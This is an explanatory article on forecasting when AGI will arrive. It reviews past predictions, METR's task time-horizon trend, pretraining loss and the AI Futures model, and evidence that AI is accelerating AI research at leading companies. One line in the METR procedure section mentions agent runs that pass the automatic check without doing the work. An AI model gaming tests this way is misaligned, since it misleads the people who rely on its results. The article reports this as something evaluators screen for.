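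Later doubters have done worse on specific dates. Paul Christiano bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that no AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger records that Yudkowsky won. Christiano is not a sceptic in general, and now thinks superintelligence may be very near. Other sceptical claims are hard to score. Gary Marcus said deep learning was "hitting a wall" but gave no date and no test that would refute him. In 1977 John McCarthy, who co-founded the field, said AI would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that almost nothing could prove it wrong.

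### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI*, by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), is the most quoted study of this record. It uses a database of 257 published statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these dates into a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. Predictions often differed by fifty years. About 36% of them placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, far enough away that the forecaster was unlikely to be refuted soon. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

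Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for expertise. The 62 supposed experts were almost certainly the predictions labelled "expert authority", which described how somebody had reached a date, not whether that person was an expert. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding in 2026 without the correction.

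AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned set of 65 predictions, with the forecasters properly sorted into groups. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The comparison covers only 29 people, and most of the dates are still in the future, so it can't show which group is more accurate.

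Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions were probably flawed, because they resembled the 15 that had already failed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a selection bias in this argument. By 2012, a 1990 prediction of AI in fifteen years had already failed, while one of AI in fifty years could still come true. Failed predictions are therefore mostly short ones, however good the remaining predictions are.

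Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. Forecasters may have been ignoring new evidence, but a reasonable forecaster can also keep giving the same waiting time. For example, someone who thinks AI has a steady 3% chance of arriving each year will always give it a 50% chance of arriving within about 23 years.

Armstrong and Sotala's study is a weak guide to current forecasts. The median predicted date in its database is 2030, so most of the predictions had not failed when they wrote, and many still haven't. Forecasters also no longer always put AI about twenty years away, as the sharp fall in the Metaculus median between 2020 and early 2025 shows. But the study's warning about feedback still applies. Experts judge best when they make similar decisions repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI has had that experience.

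### Who makes forecasts, and why

Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 collected predictions to the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interview series. People who volunteer a prediction also tend to have something exciting to say. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later, though only about half of the comparisons showed a clear gap.

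Academic researchers have incentives both to exaggerate and to be cautious. In 1982 the AI scientist Patrick Winston recalled that when funding was scarce, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". But after the early promises failed, many learned to avoid forecasting ambitious dates. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, at the height of a commercial boom, to warn colleagues that high expectations could end in disaster. Surveys of researchers cover a wider group than the people trying to build AGI, but publishing papers on one type of algorithm does not make someone good at judging the whole field.

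Superforecasters have the least to gain from any particular answer, since they built their reputations on accuracy. But they did so on political and economic questions, and many know little about AI. Critics known for doubting AI would lose some of their reputation by conceding that progress is fast, just as a company that has promised AGI to investors would be embarrassed to concede a delay.

Leaders of AI companies have the plainest motive to exaggerate. 80,000 Hours nevertheless counts them among the most accurate about recent progress, if somewhat too optimistic. A motive makes a claim weaker evidence, but it does not make the claim false. Bayes' rule shows why:

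odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim, if AGI is near) / P(claim, if AGI is far)

Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it is not. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI was near should raise that estimate only to about 34% after hearing the announcement. If the executive would make the announcement either way, the estimate should stay at 30%. The listener has reason to lower it only if executives are more likely to make the claim when AGI is far away.

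### From many small questions to one large one

A weather forecaster can compare hundreds of forecasts of a 70% chance of rain with what happened, but there is no such series for AGI. Forecasters may also build a good record on short-term questions through habits that would fail when something unprecedented occurs, such as always expecting little change. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did no better over 38 settled questions than a rule that assumed no change, or one that continued the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

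The tournament also gave a direct but limited test of whether the best short-range forecasters are also the best long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so the most accurate forecasters did not share a distinctive view of the distant future that others could adopt. A harder test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

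Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress through "grind", meaning a large amount of work that is already understood, from progress that needs a new insight. Managers can estimate how long grind will take reasonably well, but it is very hard to predict when an insight will come. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had been open since 1859, which suggested to them that a solution was probably not close. An AGI forecast is therefore more trustworthy if the remaining work is mostly grind, but forecasters disagree about whether it is.

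### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI progress can affect the progress they predict. Researchers call such predictions "performative", a term that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains in a discussion of forecasting by AI systems. Moore's law is the standard example. It began as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a computer chip was growing. Chip companies came to expect their rivals to keep up that pace, so each invested enough to avoid falling behind. From the 1990s, the American industry's association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology plans, which helped firms and investors coordinate their spending. Gordon Moore himself said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues recount.

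A forecast of early AGI can help bring AGI about sooner by attracting money and talented people. It can also prompt regulation or a deliberate slowdown, which would delay AGI and make a reasonable forecast look wrong. Pessimism can also affect progress. In 1973, a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, which made slow progress in Britain more likely.

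High expectations alone cannot produce the ideas that researchers lack. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but human-level AI did not follow. Under Moore's law, engineers had a series of measurable targets and a fair idea how to reach each one. Forecasts of AGI can attract as much money, but researchers disagree about whether they already know the steps to reach it.

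## What do measured trends in AI ability predict?

Measured trends let forecasters estimate when AI will reach a given level without knowing which steps will take it there. The best-known measurement, METR's time horizon, has grown fast enough to suggest that AI will complete month-long software projects between late 2027 and late 2029. That range reflects only different estimates of the growth rate. This forecast applies to self-contained software tasks, and nobody has a reliable way to turn it into a date for AGI.

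### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times.
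2. An AI agent tries each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools, and a program scores the result. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent passed the check without doing the work.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

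The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which makes the chance of success on a task of length t

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k],

where h is the 50% horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. P(t) equals 80% when (t/h)^k is a quarter. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

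### From three hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, and the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75.

At one doubling every seven months, that takes about 40 months. At one every four months, it takes about 23. Other endpoints give very different dates:

| Endpoint at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
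|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 1.4 | February 2027 | October 2026 |
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | September 2029 | April 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | October 2031 | June 2029 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | September 2032 | End of 2029 |

The seven-month figure comes from the original paper and covers 2019 to early 2025. Growth has been faster since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. If the time horizon kept doubling every 89 days, it would reach one working month in October 2027.

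The required success rate matters about as much as the growth rate. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Going from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the top of the reliable range, to one of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 24 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one. But a company that accepts a 50% success rate on month-long projects must find and redo the failures, which is expensive when each project takes a month of skilled work.

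METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is the length of task that the models complete 50% of the time, which is METR's usual headline measure, AI would reach a working month at the same success rate around July 2027. Starting from 16 hours in May and doubling every four months gives almost the same date. But the new measurements use a different set of tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck.

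Extrapolation can go wrong over a single year. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case growth had sped up. She put the chance of a horizon above about 40 hours at only 20%. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecast much too conservative. The working week that Faisal reports is close to her 40-hour figure.

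### How solid is the trend?

The growth rate is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's contractors were consistently slower or faster than typical professionals. A shift of that size would move the date when the trend reaches any given horizon by about 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

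The measured growth rate could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent models would appear to have improved less than they did. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because GPT-4's estimated horizon fell and those of newer models rose. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, a strong model's result depends on a few successes and failures, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models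 by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

A deeper problem is that doublings may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

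METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025. The models released between them crossed the range where gains are unusually easy, which probably made growth since 2023 look faster than the underlying improvement. But horizons have since grown from one hour to about a working week, and Fithian's result gives no reason to expect unusually easy gains in that range.

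Other measures also show faster progress from about 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found an acceleration in three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Companies were also making heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a training program rewards its successes. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work. If so, the acceleration may be real but limited to fewer kinds of work than the time-horizon chart suggests.

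### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the network predicts text that developers have kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives some probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of such probabilities over N words or pieces of words:

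loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N].

If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the word adds 0.69 to the sum, while at 90% it adds 0.11. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

Loss became important to forecasters because it falls predictably as compute rises. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that it followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Developers can use such scaling laws to estimate how a large model will perform before paying to train it. The laws also imply diminishing returns, since with unchanged methods each further reduction of 11% requires ten times as much compute as the last.

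The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen much faster than before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, published loss figures for its models and argued that developers should use them as a common measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and a test set taken from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year, in relative terms, before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

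The faster period covers only about nine months at one company, and it may be a recovery from an unusually slow period. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing power it had already accumulated. The rapid fall would then end soon, as the backlog ran out, but it could continue if AI is now finding better training methods.

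The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the change is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the test set is small. He adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The new method came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier trend but cannot by itself explain a break in 2026.

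Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture because it happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point, but adds that loss helps developers forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends.

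Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. It scores open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models such as OpenAI's.

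A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in ability, and neither the ECI nor a second capability index, the MCI, shows a similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Nobody knows what value of loss would correspond to AGI, so extending the loss trend does not give a date for its arrival.

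### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which has changed its forecasts several times in 2026, bases its timelines on METR's measurements. The team called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The team's model starts with forecasts of how many researchers a leading company will employ and how much computing power it will have for training and experiments. It uses these to estimate effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

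The next step converts effective compute into a time horizon. The forecaster chooses the current doubling time, decides whether later doublings will come faster or slower, and sets the horizon at which AI counts as an automated coder, meaning a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The model then estimates how AI improves at choosing experiments and judging results, until it surpasses the best human researchers and eventually reaches superintelligence. AI also speeds up research, which raises effective compute and makes the later stages arrive sooner. The team runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of results gives a probability for each year.

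The forecast date for an automated coder depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In a simple extrapolation from Mythos's time horizon of 3.1 hours to a horizon of one working year, that change brings the automated coder forward by 14 months.

Whether doublings themselves speed up matters almost as much, and the evidence for it is weaker. A person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one, so AI might also find each doubling easier than the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months:

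| Each doubling compared with the one before | Time from 3.1 hours to one working year |
|---|---|
| 10% longer | 57 months |
| The same | 37 months |
| 10% shorter | 25 months |

In the last case the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, since 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. That is possible if an infinite horizon means only that AI can do tasks of any length as reliably as a person. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But a gradual speed-up is hard to detect in a short series, and the doubling time has since fallen.

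METR's *Notes* describes a simpler version of the model, with only eight adjustable quantities. In this version, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, later than the team's current forecasts. Thomas Kwa published it in February 2026, before METR had measured Mythos or the autumn models.

Cotra's 2020 forecast, a predecessor of these models, used the human brain as a reference rather than AI test results. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her estimates ranged from around 10²⁴ operations, the amount one brain performs while growing up, to around 10⁴¹, the amount performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then forecast when a company could afford each amount, which gave a median date of about 2050. Today's forecasters can start from what AI does, which avoids this 10¹⁷-fold range,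 but they must decide which tasks are representative.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people METR timed had never seen the project, and an employee who knows it would often be much faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore does what a new contractor could do in a day, which may take somebody experienced only an hour or two. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

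Automatic scoring also makes AI look more useful than it is. METR asked the maintainers of software projects to review changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The maintainers found about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests not good enough to accept. In November, METR added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

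Developers can unintentionally inflate results if benchmark answers end up in the training data (contamination). METR reduces this risk by keeping some of its tasks private. Saturation, when the best models pass nearly every task, is harder to avoid. In January 2026, METR already had few tasks that the newest models failed, and writing longer ones is slow because somebody has to spend days or weeks doing each one to measure how long it takes.

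The strongest challenge to extrapolation comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with the same models' success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam's benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

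Part of this gap may come from how the horizons were compared. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, and METR had not measured them directly. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as requested. If these make up 15% of all tasks, a model must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which greatly shortens its horizon. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, and a constant share of impossible tasks does not easily explain that.

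A constant gap would delay a forecast by less than the ratios suggest. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at one doubling every four months. A growing gap would be far more serious, because adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct it.

### Money, chips and electricity

These extrapolations all assume that whatever drives progress will keep growing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, argues that the fast growth since 2024 is partly temporary. Companies at first used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the total, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as the total does. The post predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show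 no slowdown yet.

Total compute depends on money, chips and electricity. The compute used to train leading models grew roughly four- to fivefold a year in the decade to 2024. Another four years of fourfold annual growth would multiply it by 256. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, the cost of a training run would still rise 67-fold, for example from $1 billion to $67 billion. If chips became more energy-efficient at the same rate, a run's power demand would rise from, say, 100 megawatts to 6,700, about the output of six or seven large nuclear reactors. Companies can spread training over several sites, but new power plants and chip factories take years to build, and investors will pay for them only if they expect enough revenue in return.

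Better algorithms can make up for some of a compute shortage. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. But if gains from algorithms slowed along with compute, the forecast dates would be much later. Suppose growth in effective compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year and horizons kept rising in step with it. Horizons would then double every eight months instead of every four, and AI that can reliably complete a month of software work would arrive in early 2030 instead of April 2028.

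## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development at one leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research. A single doubling of the pace would bring forecast dates forward, but the shortest timelines require each improvement in AI to speed up the next, even if computing power stops growing. Whether that happens depends largely on the returns to research effort, a ratio called r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and published estimates range from about 0.8 to 4.

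### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they add to the effective workforce of the company that runs them, and that larger workforce then builds better AI systems. Older technologies had loops too, since better chips run better chip-design tools, but people still did most of the designing.

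AI could also improve chips, but chip factories take years to build, while a company can start using a better model almost immediately. Most analyses therefore hold computing power fixed and examine whether better software is enough to keep the feedback loop going. "Software" here includes algorithms, training data, code and how a company organises its research.

Let A be the quality of the software, for example how much useful work a model does with a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. The standard model is

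growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if λ is below 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, a model that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A and

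growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 23% more if r is 0.7.

Even if r is above 1, progress may accelerate only modestly. With r = 1.2 and β = 1, software has to become 100,000 times better before progress is ten times as fast as today. If physical limits allowed only a 100-fold improvement on the same chips, the pace would peak at about 2.5 times today's.

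### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in some field with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a new estimate and collects earlier ones:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
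| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the first range lies wholly above 1. Computing power grew quickly in the same years, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, and Chan and colleagues accept that this would make r too high. They also point out that the older estimates measure how cheaply developers can train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how cheaply they can run one. But most of the estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, which makes r look lower.

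Tadepalli's own calculation uses the cost of running models. Efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which puts r just above 1. But a headcount leaves out the help staff were already getting from AI. If that help was growing, research effort rose faster than headcount, and the true r is lower.

Tadepalli also objects that the simple model describes AI with a single number, which implies that enough first-year students could replace any brilliant researcher. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay the rest of the research. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks,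 and the number of automated researchers does not grow.

Capability seems to be improving fast enough. Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. This gives a ratio of 3.45, and anything above 1 is sufficient. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this does not mean an explosion has a 49% probability, because the data are noisy and come from the past. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

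### When experiments are the scarce input

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute researchers need to test ideas. Suppose research effort R depends equally on labour L and experiment compute E, so that R = √(L × E). If AI multiplies labour while E stays fixed, R grows only with the square root of A, and r has to exceed 2 instead of 1. None of the central estimates in the table is that high.

The limit is stricter if thinking cannot replace experiments at all. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for results, doing the thinking and coding ten times faster speeds up the project 1.8 times, and doing them instantly would only double its speed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models this bottleneck and derives an upper bound on how much progress can speed up as intelligence increases.

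How tight the limit is in practice depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If every useful test has to grow along with the largest models, that advantage disappears. Chan and colleagues write that in this second case, the limited data suggest software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody has settled which case is closer to the truth. Developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one.

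AI could also loosen the limit by choosing better experiments. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. If better choices waste fewer experiments, the same chips will yield more progress than the square-root calculation implies, because that calculation holds the value of each experiment fixed. But researchers still have to run an experiment to find out whether a prediction was right.

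### What the companies' data show

| Evidence (2026) | Measure | Result | Who controlled the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, November | Growth of a capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Anthropic supplied and redacted it; METR analysed it |
| OpenAI, November | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 46%, up from 23% in March | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 26%, up from 1% in March | Anthropic |
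| Anthropic, June | Code shipped per engineer per quarter | 8 times as much as in 2021–2025 | Anthropic |

METR's study is the most thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen staff, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the team estimated that progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Other ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

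Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same pace before and after it. Including the unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure of its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

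Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR does not accept payment for such work, though it does depend on companies for access.

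Anthropic's earlier conduct does not fit very well with the obvious suspicion that it wanted to look fast just before selling shares to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document called a factor above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

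OpenAI's figures measure task completion, not the pace of progress. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments. OpenAI published the task-completion figures on 18 November in a second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models.

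Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or new research ideas, though "to different degrees depending on the task", as Chan and colleagues note. Such wide use could be speeding up AI development a lot or only a little.

A company's code output is also a poor measure of acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers' total output has more than doubled, if each line of code is worth as much as before. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions.

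### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as from better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
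2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work by a factor of about twelve, which is close to Cotra's result. But self-reports are weak support because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

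Cotra concludes that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But in the same calculation, a tenfold gain in labour only doubled the pace of progress. On the same assumptions, doubling it again would take roughly another fivefold gain in labour, even without accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. AI can supply that gain only if its usefulness to researchers keeps growing by large factors.

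### The case for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues make the most detailed recent argument that AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Chan's co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate AI research.

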